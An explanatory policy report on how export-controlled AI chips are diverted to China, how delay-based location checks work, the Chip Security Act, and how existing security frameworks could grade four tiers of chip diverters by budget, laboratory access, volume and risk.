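# Who diverts export-controlled AI chips, and what each group could do against location checks

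## How export-controlled chips are diverted and how their location can be checked

The United States restricts who may buy the chips that train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, has applied these restrictions since 2022, mainly to keep the most capable chips out of China. Chips reach China anyway, and C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, mapped routes that were still active in September 2026, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia.

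Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place, user or use for which it had no export authorisation. A diverter is anyone who carries out or finances a diversion, or knowingly buys diverted chips. Governments have mostly fought diversion with paperwork, inspections and prosecutions. Location verification is a newer idea. It is a technical check that a particular chip is where its owner says it is. Congress is close to requiring such a check, and how strong it needs to be depends on who will try to fool it.

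### The chips and the companies that sell them

An AI accelerator is a processor built to multiply large tables of numbers very fast, which is most of the work in training or running a neural network. Accelerators grew out of graphics processors, so people in the industry still call them GPUs. Nvidia, the leading designer, sells them in generations, starting with Hopper (the H100 and H200), then Blackwell, then Vera Rubin. They are usually sold in servers rather than as bare chips. A typical server holds eight accelerators with fast links between them and weighs well over 100 kg. Data centres connect hundreds or thousands of these servers into one cluster.

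US export rules classify advanced chips under number 3A090, and the computers and assemblies that contain them under 4A090. The main test in the October 2023 version of the rules was a score called total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that scores 4,800 or more falls under 3A090. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Sending such a chip to China requires a licence, and the Trump administration has granted licences for the H200 case by case.

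Chips may change hands several times between designer and user. Nvidia sells some directly to end customers. Others go to server makers such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, and many of the finished machines then pass through distributors and resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists only three major distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). They rarely sell to end customers directly, and instead sell through resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world. The chips end up in a data centre, which may belong to the company that uses them or to a "neocloud", a cloud provider that specialises in renting out GPUs.

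Sales records become less complete with each resale. Nvidia knows its distributors, but it may never learn who bought a server from a reseller two steps further down the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that nobody could feasibly follow the full paper trail of every chip.

### One server's route through a third country

In an invented but typical case, a distributor sells an eight-chip server to a reseller in Singapore, which sells it to a young Malaysian company. The company's order names a local data centre as the place of use, and the paperwork appears to be in order. The company takes delivery at a warehouse, changes the labels and gives the crate to a freight forwarder, with a declaration that describes ordinary computer parts bound for Hong Kong. A broker there moves the crate into mainland China, where a data centre installs the server. The diversion is the shipment out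 of Malaysia, and by then the last American firm in the chain is several sales away.

A forbidden user can also gain the use of a chip without the chip moving. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator can also need a licence when it starts to serve such a customer with chips it already has. If an operator in Malaysia served a Chinese customer without the required licence, its servers would still pass any location check.

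The older ways of checking a chip's location all have known weaknesses. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks low because people forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures. They rate on-site inspections high, but each one requires trained staff and a trip abroad, and inspectors can still be deceived. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men affiliated with Super Micro had staged non-working replica servers, with serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped to China. Video tours cost less but are easier to fake. Under a random return request, BIS would name a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Each post would need secure storage and trained staff. BIS also has little money for any of these methods, so there is interest in checks that run automatically. The administration requested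 $450 million for the whole agency for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close the funding gap.

### Timing a chip's reply

Satellite positioning looks like the obvious tool, and it suits the task badly. GPS signals often fail to penetrate the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. They are also easy to counterfeit: IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cost of faking one at as little as $200. The report favours delay-based verification, which relies on the fact that a signal needs time to travel. One round goes like this:

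1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its attestation key, a secret stored in the chip with which it proves its identity, and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid one shows that the holder of this particular key replied, and that the reply is not a recording, since nobody could have known the number beforehand.
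4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

If a signal travels at speed *v* and takes time *t* to reach the chip and return, the chip can be no further away than *v* × *t* / 2. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km.

The true distance is nearly always shorter than the bound, because cables take detours, routers queue traffic, and the chip needs a moment to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the bound, which remains valid but becomes less precise. Precision therefore varies widely. IAPS gives a range from about 10 km to about 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the conditions. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best from the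 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

That is often enough for export control. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is close to 2,000 km away, so a chip that responds to a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds is outside China by a wide margin. Ruling out China is harder for chips in northern Vietnam, because Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border and a landmark there would need replies in under 1.5 milliseconds. The usefulness of the check therefore depends heavily on where the landmarks are.

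A fast reply shows that a chip is near where it should be, but a slow one proves very little. If a reply takes 35 milliseconds to reach the Singapore landmark, the chip could be anywhere within 3,500 km, an area that includes Malaysia and a good part of China. The chip may have moved, or the data centre may have a poor connection that week, and someone has to find out which. The check also assumes that the key is still inside the chip, that the landmark reports its measurements truthfully and that no network path is faster than the formula allows. A capable attacker can target each of these assumptions.

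The method works only on chips that have power and a network connection. It cannot locate a chip in a crate or warehouse, so in the Malaysian example it would detect nothing while the server was in transit. IAPS lists chips that never report, or that stop reporting, among the things a regulator could investigate. But a regulator can notice a missing report only if it expected one, so IAPS wants the check paired with a central registry that records each chip's owner and declared location. Without the registry, a diverter could evade the check just by keeping the chip offline.

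The published costs of checking location are small. Avellar and Grunewald put firmware development at under $1 million and a network of landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS's own summary gives a lower figure of less than $1 million to set up a software-only scheme and maintain it for several years. The higher figures are safer for planning because they allow for a landmark network at scale. At the highest estimate, a year of landmarks would be about half of one per cent of the $2.4 billion Nvidia took in from sales of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026. All these figures are for a basic check, with no special protection for the key inside the chip.

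### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia already has a product that reports where its chips are. It introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service for data-centre owners. Nvidia describes it mainly as a maintenance tool in its technical description. A small program on each server sends readings on temperature, power, faults and configuration to a central dashboard. The program is free and open source, and it only reads data. According to TechSpot, it cannot disable a GPU.

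The technical description explains how the service confirms a chip's identity but not how it finds the chip's location. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia uses the principle set out above, with communication delays to its own servers. They also mention a rudimentary prototype that worked on the H100, a Hopper chip. In Fleet Intelligence, though, attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Owners of Hopper servers can use the dashboard but don't get cryptographic proof of identity. This is a gap because Hopper chips are still controlled and many are already deployed.

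On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify the identity and location of their products in BIS audits. It said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a modest number for a company whose own cloud fleet runs to hundreds of thousands. Voltgrid News found no start date in the announcement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers who fail to comply. The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so it might not cover the young Malaysian company in the example, which never meant to run a data centre.

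### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal duty rather than a seller's policy. A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced it on 15 May 2025, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a companion bill. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the Act as covering chips under export-control classifications 3A090 and 4A090. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026.

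At the start of December 2026, the Act was not yet law but had a good chance of passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill, but they have passed one every year for half a century.

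The Act may not lead to timed pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which calls for a "chip security mechanism" and accepts periodic on-site audits as one. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirement, compared with 180 days in the 2025 draft. Stronger mechanisms would wait for a study due within two years, and Commerce could then take up to two more years to require them. Exporters would also have to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place, or when they find signs of tampering. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, and the final wording may differ.

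Supporters describe the Act as a light measure. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says it prescribes no particular technology and argues that the United States could export more chips if it were confident about where they end up. *The Chip Security Act*, by the AI-safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, responds to the claim that the law would put kill switches into chips by quoting a clause that rules out that reading. Companies that track sensitive shipments also back the bill, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026), though they might expect some business from it.

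The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that a location feature gives hackers one more piece of software to attack, in machines that allied countries also depend on. Nvidia has questioned the need for tracking. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports a statement in which the company called the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has.

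The industry's case against the feasibility of location checks has weakened. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him in technical talks that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. One politician's memory of a conversation would be weak evidence on its own, but two weeks later Nvidia announced that it would require its own location tool. It is now fairly clear that a cooperative owner can show where a chip is. Whether the check works against an owner who wants to cheat is much less clear and depends on the owner.

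### Four kinds of attacker

Diverters fall into four tiers. A small seller is an individual or tiny firm that moves a few chips when a chance arises. An organised network is a group of several people who ship chips repeatedly, using front companies and false papers. A funded buyer is a company that obtains diverted chips for its own use and has its own engineers and a large chip budget. A state programme is an intelligence, military or state-directed effort with national laboratories and legal protection at home. Any of them may recruit an insider, meaning an employee or owner in the legitimate supply chain who helps a diverter.

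The choice among them matters because an attack has both a one-off development cost and a cost for each chip. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a method of copying attestation keys costs $1 million to develop and $1,000 per chip to use. A small seller with one eight-chip server would pay $126,000 per chip, far more than the chip is worth, while a funded buyer with 10,000 chips would pay $1,100 per chip, which it could easily afford.

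Defenders can spend money on hardening, which makes an attack more expensive. If the development cost rises tenfold, the funded buyer pays $2,000 a chip, while the small seller, who had already given up, is unaffected. If the per-chip cost rises tenfold, the funded buyer's total cost goes from $11 million to $101 million. Protection that forces an attacker to open every chip by hand therefore helps a good deal against bulk buyers but adds almost nothing against small sellers. A state programme might pay the higher cost in either case.

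IAPS reasons along similar lines. It considers even easily faked methods such as GPS adequate for an owner who is very worried about getting caught. It expects delay-based checks to deter most adversaries but says technically advanced ones could manipulate them. It thinks adding a chip registry would make spoofing at scale impractical for most attackers short of a nation-state. This is a judgement, not a test result, and some non-state attackers might still be able to spoof at scale.

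Manufacturers can send a firmware update to suitable chips already in use, but stronger physical protection for the key requires a new chip design and can't be added to servers already sold. A regulator that insists on a check no state could defeat may therefore wait years for it, and until then even small sellers would face no check.

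## How other fields grade attackers

IAPS expects timing checks plus a chip registry to stop most attackers short of a nation-state. That category includes both a person with one server and a company with a billion-dollar chip budget. Other fields grade attackers more precisely. Cybersecurity analysts grade them by the resources behind an operation, and smart-card laboratories by the effort an attack takes. Two recent papers also define attackers specifically for AI hardware.

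### Operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, devised a scale of attackers for a report on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that hold a trained AI model's abilities. It calls the steps operational capacity and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Two years later Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprinted the definitions unchanged:

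| Step | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking tools | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
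| OC4 | 100, from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations a leading state cares about most |

These figures describe a single operation, not everything a company or country can do. A firm might spend billions on chips but only $500,000 on defeating a location check, which would make that effort OC3 by budget. Likewise, the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The budget rises a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, so a $50 million attack, which a large company could pay for, fits neither level well.

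RAND's scale gives each attacker a single level, though RAND acknowledges that attackers vary separately in funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access. Each level includes everything the lower levels can do. Insiders fit this scale poorly. They have far less money and skill than a ten-person criminal team, but RAND puts both at OC3 because a defender needs to invest about as much to stop either. A chip diverter of any size might recruit an insider, so access should be rated separately when the scale is used for chips.

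A matching set of security levels, SL1 to SL5, grades the defences. An SL3 system can probably stop OC3 operations, and the other levels work the same way, though the wording is more cautious for SL5, where someone could "plausibly" claim that a system stops most OC5 operations. Each level has a list of minimum measures, added to those of the levels below. At SL2, an AI company keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and a second, independent layer of security. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

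The attacker side of this framework is much more useful for location checks than the defence side. Most of the measures are designed for a defender who controls the building and employs the staff, but a diverted chip sits in the attacker's building. RAND comes closest to this situation when it warns that companies will find their weights significantly harder to secure if they are based in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

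### How solid the steps are

The steps and levels are based on expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people: six from government national security, six prominent in the information security industry, 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and scored each from 1 to 5 at every OC step by how likely a single operation was to succeed. The experts gave estimates, commented on draft scores and then debated them in workshops.

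The published scores are approximate. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls each score a "center of mass" of opinion. It discarded claims that an attack was infeasible where the record showed that such actors had already done it. Each score describes the most capable actor at that step and accounts for the attacker's willingness to go ahead given the cost and risk. A low score could therefore mean that the attacker lacks the skill or that the attack isn't worth the trouble. The difference matters to a regulator because penalties can change only the attacker's willingness.

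The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and more about ordinary hacking than about physical access, supply chains and human spying. Secrecy probably explains part of this, since many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also cautions that estimates of an attack's cost understate what states can do, because states have often already paid for the tools.

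This is a problem for anyone grading chip diverters, because opinions varied most in the area that includes opening a chip or tampering with its supply chain, and at the levels where state programmes belong. An OC2 or OC3 label has something like a consensus behind it, while an OC5 label is closer to a range of informed guesses. All the scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that some could change substantially.

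### Moving the scale to a new asset

The 2026 RAND report is a useful precedent because it took a scale built for AI model weights and applied it to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. An employee can give away an insight in a conversation, without copying the terabytes of data that weights take up.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker steps and revised the lists of attacks and defences. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The experts judged which attacks an attacker at each step could carry out and how well the available measures would counter them. The team then compared the two sets of judgements to find where a proposed security level was too weak or unnecessarily strong. The final list has 44 attacks, most carried over from 2024 and six specific to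 insights.

The findings depended heavily on the asset. Several attacks were feasible even for OC1, including the use of exposed passwords and loose talk by former employees, because they rely more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Compromising the hardware supply chain was much harder for OC1 and OC2. The experts also disagreed about physical protection along professional lines. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that the advanced measures were worth the money, while most from intelligence thought them essential against states.

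A location scheme would need the same exercise: someone would have to list the ways to fool the check and work out which operations could manage each one before choosing a level. The level could differ between parts of the scheme. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. A regulator might want more protection for the attestation key than for the owner's paperwork.

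### Points for an attack on a smart card

Smart-card laboratories grade the attack without specifying who the attacker is. They work under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. The laboratory tries to break the card, then awards points for the effort the attack requires. The total is called the attack potential, and a higher total means the card is harder to break. TU Graz's *LV 07 implementation attacks* (2024), a university lecture, lists the bands as no rating, basic, enhanced-basic, moderate and high. Under this system, "secure" always means secure against an attacker of a stated potential.

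Smart cards have their own version of the points table. In an older set of conference slides, CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, explained that this was partly because research on attacks moved extremely fast and powerful attacks were "not necessarily costly". Grading attackers by budget alone could therefore underrate those with little money.

The current table is in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), part of a body of guidance that European certification authorities share. It uses six factors:

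- the time the attack takes
- the attacker's expertise
- the knowledge of the design that the attacker needs, graded by how closely the manufacturer guards it
- access to the device
- equipment
- the use of open samples, or of samples whose secrets the attacker already knows

The laboratory scores each attack twice. "Identification" covers working out the attack and showing that it succeeds once. "Exploitation" covers repeating it on another device, and the method assumes that a different person does this using a written script. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), in the version from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that the industry wanted the split because people who rely on certified cards need to know how much effort an attack still takes once a script is on the internet. The split closely matches the one-off cost and per-chip cost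 of defeating a location check.

These are the official points for time and expertise:

| Factor | Level | First success | Each repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Time | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| Time | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| Time | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| Time | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient: can follow an existing procedure | 2 | 2 |
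| Expertise | Expert: can devise or adapt attacks, or run complex tools | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise | Experts in several separate fields | 7 | 6 |

Suppose a physical attack extracts the attestation key from one chip. Specialists in two separate fields need more than a month to make it work, which scores 5 points for time and 7 for expertise. A trained technician with their script can then repeat it on another chip in a few days, which adds 4 points for time and 2 for expertise. On these two factors the attack scores 5 + 7 + 4 + 2 = 18. A laboratory would add the points for the other four factors before assigning a band.

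The score depends a good deal on how hard the break is to repeat. If each further chip takes an expert two or three weeks, the repeat earns 6 + 4 points and the total rises to 22. If all the chips share one secret, the total falls to 12, because the script would already contain the secret and reusing it generally earns no points. Separate keys in each chip therefore raise the score a lot, even when they don't make the first break any harder.

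The method's most important limit when applied to diversion is that it scores one repeat of an attack, regardless of how many the attacker needs. An attack gets the same points whether it is used on eight chips or 10,000. If each repeat takes three working days, one technician could get through an eight-chip server in about five weeks, but 10,000 chips would take 30,000 working days, or roughly 120 technicians working for a year.

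Evaluators can dismiss an attack as "not practical" if it would finish too late to be useful, but this rule also needs care when applied to chips. In ENISA's example, the issuer deactivates a card's key within days of a reported loss, so a week-long attack is pointless. But a diverter won't report a diverted chip as lost, so an attack on its key could take months and still be useful unless a regulator notices the diversion by other means. ENISA suggests three to five years, about the life of a card generation, as a cautious general limit on attack time.

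This grading also relies heavily on judgement. Evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months on a device, and they often estimate how much effort it would take to repeat an attack instead of repeating it. The developer can dispute the points, and if the parties can't agree, the certification body decides.

A companion document, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), covers larger equipment, which is physically more like a server. It adds the attacker's window of opportunity as a factor. This factor matters for a machine in a public place, but a diverter with a server in its own building can take as long as it likes.

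### FIPS 140-3 and the IBM classes

FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, grades each device by its protections. In physical terms, Level 1 requires little beyond production-grade parts. Level 2 requires tampering to leave visible signs, for instance on seals or coatings. A Level 3 device erases its keys when somebody opens its cover, and a Level 4 device detects intrusion from any direction and withstands abnormal voltages and temperatures. RAND mentions the standard as an example of a narrow framework that is concrete at the expense of flexibility. A customer can specify "Level 3" in a contract, but can't tell from the level alone whether a funded buyer or a state could get in.

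Abraham and colleagues at IBM took the opposite approach in a 1991 paper on the company's Transaction Security System, sorting attackers into three classes. Clever outsiders are intelligent but know little about the system, have only moderately good equipment and tend to exploit existing weaknesses. Knowledgeable insiders have specialised training and experience, and may have access to most of the system. Funded organisations can assemble teams of specialists, buy the best tools and recruit knowledgeable insiders.

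The IBM classes aren't defined by numbers, so two assessors could easily place the same company in different classes. But the classes handle recruitment well, because an insider can act alone or as part of a larger organisation's team. This matches chip diversion more closely than RAND's scale, which puts insiders on one fixed step.

### Attackers on AI hardware

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed ways to monitor or control AI chips and divides their attackers into three groups by what each group could do with a chip in its possession.

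Commercial actors want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. Ansari expects them to attack mostly through software, for example by changing firmware that the chip checks only weakly. Existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle stop this. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries could also use commercially available tools for physical attacks, but only on selected targets. Nation-states have semiconductor laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits.

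Ansari argues that even for states, individually editing or probing thousands of chips is "economically implausible". The more serious danger from a state, in Ansari's view, is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, because it would affect a whole production run at once. Ansari therefore wants circumvention to cost the commercial and non-state groups more than compliance, and wants attacks by states to leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

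The claim about bulk attacks is plausible, but Ansari doesn't support it with a cost per chip. The 120 technicians in the smart-card example show why that cost matters. Most smugglers couldn't employ that many people, but a state could certainly afford the wages. It might still not be able to get enough laboratory equipment.

Ansari's three groups are also an imperfect fit for chip diversion. Ansari defines them for controls built into the chip, such as meters that count its computations, and discusses location tracking elsewhere in the paper. None of the groups covers a lone reseller with no engineers, who is weaker than all three. A large AI company that buys diverted chips is also hard to place, because it has a commercial motive but could afford the physical attacks that Ansari assigns to non-state groups.

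*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small security circuits throughout a chip, each of which blocks some essential operation unless it has recently received a valid licence. The main attacker Petrie considers is a well-funded, non-state project with significant hardware expertise that tries to unlock chips in secret, for example with $1 billion. In the "ambitious" case, a nation-state has the chips and attacks them openly, perhaps with inside knowledge of how they were designed and made.

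The clandestine project's budget reaches the top of OC5, but the project lacks the legal cover and decades of infrastructure that RAND includes in that level. It also has to stay hidden, which limits whom it can hire and what it can buy. Petrie's attacker therefore has a mix of strengths and limits that RAND's single scale can't represent. A rich company that secretly buys diverted chips might be similar.

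Petrie also says the design's main goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. Unlocking 50 chips at great expense would not defeat that goal, although a smart-card laboratory would count the first unlocked chip as a successful attack. If the project spent its whole $1 billion on unlocking 10,000 chips, each would cost $100,000 to unlock, which is probably more than the chip is worth. But Petrie doesn't specify how much of the money would go into the attack or how long the attack would run.

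These figures are a designer's assumptions, not estimates of who the real attackers are. It is also unclear whether the design would withstand such an attacker. Petrie allows fewer than 40,000 transistors for each security circuit, and Ansari thinks this looks tight once designers add the protections that smart cards and payment terminals have needed.

Even if the off-switch met its goal, that would not mean a location check would too. The chip in Petrie's main design only verifies a licence that somebody else has signed, so it holds no secret worth extracting. A location check, however, depends on a secret attestation key, and an attacker who copies that key can answer the check from somewhere else without altering the chip.

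### What each scale records

Petrie's threat model is the only one of these scales that specifies a number of chips. None of them measures fear of punishment separately, although Petrie's distinction between secret and open attackers comes close.

| Scale | What it grades | What it records | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 to OC5 (RAND) | An operation | People, time, budget, infrastructure, existing access | Number of chips; laboratory equipment as a separate item; fear of punishment, except within the feasibility scores |
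| SL1 to SL5 (RAND; adapted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) | An organisation's defences | The measures needed against each OC step | Cases where the attacker owns the premises and the device |
| Attack potential (Joint Interpretation Library) | An attack on one device | Time, expertise, design knowledge, access, equipment and samples, for the first success and for a repeat | Who the attacker is; money; number of devices; fear of punishment |
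| FIPS 140-3 | A device | Built-in protection, including physical protection | The attacker's resources and motives |
| IBM classes | A type of attacker | Knowledge, tools, access, ability to form teams | Amounts of money or time; number of devices; fear of punishment |
| Three groups (Ansari) | A type of attacker on AI chips | Likely methods and whether they work in bulk | Budgets, staff and time; lone resellers |
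| Off-switch threat model (Petrie) | The attacker a design should withstand | Budget, expertise, secrecy, number of chips | Weaker attackers; time; cost per chip |

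## Grading chip diverters by budget, laboratory access, volume and risk tolerance

RAND's five steps and the scores that smart-card laboratories give to attacks are useful for grading chip diverters, but they need some changes. RAND designed its steps around thieves who break into an AI company, and the laboratories score an attack on one card. A chip diverter has usually bought the hardware and wants many chips to pass the same check for years.

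### How diverting chips differs from stealing a model

A diverter already holds the chip, unlike someone trying to steal a model's weights, who has to get into another organisation's network or building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes extracting the chip's private key as the main security problem for on-chip location checks and considers existing chips probably insecure. But that judgement assumes the attackers are the most capable states, so it is weak evidence about a reseller with one server.

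Weaker attackers may be a concern too, because Nvidia's GPUs lacked a hardware security module, a separate component that only guards keys. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that they relied instead on a processor with broader duties. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but it is unclear how it would perform on a fleet of 100,000.

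A diverter also has to make the attack work on many chips and, if each chip has its own key, must repeat the work on every one. A weight thief needs to succeed only once, and RAND notes that abusing the stolen model then takes little more than computing power and knowledge of its architecture. Even an attack that destroys only one chip in ten would add an average of $3,000 in breakage per chip attacked, at the 2023 price of $30,000 per H100 that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses. Petrie uses repetition as a defence, with a design that would force an attacker to make thousands of high-precision circuit edits per chip.

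A diverted chip has to stay hidden for its whole working life, whereas a theft of model weights is complete once the file arrives, and discovering it later doesn't make the weights secret again. If a regulator has a 2% chance each month of noticing something wrong, the chance over four years is about 62% (1 − 0.98⁴⁸). The diverter may also have to redo part of the work when the manufacturer changes the firmware.

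The owner could claim that missing chips have broken down, but this is plausible only for a few. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 2,000 would lose about nine a year, so an owner who reported 200 dead chips would need to explain why so many had failed.

The value of the chips limits what an attack is worth. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so a single theft of weights could justify a very expensive operation. Matching the GPT-4 figure would take 2,600 H100s at $30,000 each. The limit probably holds for a commercial diverter with thousands of chips, but it isn't strict, since smuggled chips can sell for more than the list price and a military laboratory that needs 50 chips might pay almost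 anything for them.

### What to record

Time, one of the dimensions behind the OC steps, matters less for a diverter who has the chip in hand, while volume and fear of punishment matter more. An assessor should record five attributes for any case:

- Money available for the attack, meaning what the diverter could spend on defeating the check. This is usually far less than the value of the goods. A network that ships $50 million of servers might keep $3 million as profit and have no engineering budget at all.
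- Laboratory access, from none through rented equipment to an owned or national laboratory.
- Insider help, including what the insider can reach. A warehouse manager can swap labels, but probably can't get at attestation keys.
- Chips per operation, counted as all the chips that depend on the same attack, however many shipments they arrive in.
- Loss if caught, including prison, fines, seized chips and lost access to future supply.

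The loss should include only what an authority could realistically impose. US export law also applies to foreign resellers, and BIS can impose civil penalties on them unilaterally, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that a criminal case against someone abroad requires an arrest and extradition. Two people who run identical schemes from different countries may therefore face very different losses. Risk tolerance, the share of that loss a diverter is willing to risk, is harder to observe, and an assessor can infer it only roughly, for instance from whether someone kept diverting chips after a warning.

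Laboratory access needs a separate entry because it doesn't rise steadily with budget. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) puts the equipment for physically reverse-engineering a chip at $500,000 to $2 million, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. At the rental price, $1 million buys 100 to 200 days, perhaps enough to work out an attack. Renting the equipment for three days per chip would add $15,000 to $30,000 to the cost of each one, between half and the full price of an H100. A diverter who owned a $2 million laboratory and processed one chip every three working days would get through about 417 in five years, at $4,800 each before wages.

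These figures are only a rough guide. They come from a proposal for a chip that protects the AI model inside it, and according to the proposal, an attacker who measures power consumption might need to spend less. A commercial laboratory might also refuse the job.

Grades should apply to the whole operation, including whoever pays for it. A courier with three GPUs in a suitcase looks like a small seller, but if an AI company sent that courier and 50 others, the operation belongs to a funded buyer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar point about cyberattacks, which typically chain several techniques together. Threat-intelligence analysts have labels for the people involved, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists seven, including agent, director and sponsor.

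### The four tiers

The table gives a starting grade for each tier. Its entries are judgements made for this comparison, not measurements, and the dollar ranges do not come from any court case or published scale.

| Tier | Money for the attack | Laboratory access | Insider help | Chips per operation | Loss if caught | Nearest OC step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small seller | Up to $10,000 | None | Occasional, usually a personal contact | 1 to 100 | Severe for the person, if within reach of the law | OC1 to OC2 |
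| Organised network | $10,000 to $1 million | None, or short rentals | Likely, at a reseller, server maker or data centre | 100 to several thousand | Severe for members within reach; front companies are replaceable | OC3 |
| Funded buyer | $1 million to $100 million | Rented or owned, with its own engineers | Likely, often through suppliers | 1,000 to tens of thousands | Large for the company; often small for staff at home | OC4, without state powers |
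| State programme | $10 million to $1 billion | National laboratories | Recruited or placed, possibly at a chip designer or manufacturer | A few for study, up to tens of thousands | Small at home; possible loss of secret methods and foreign agents | OC4 to OC5 |

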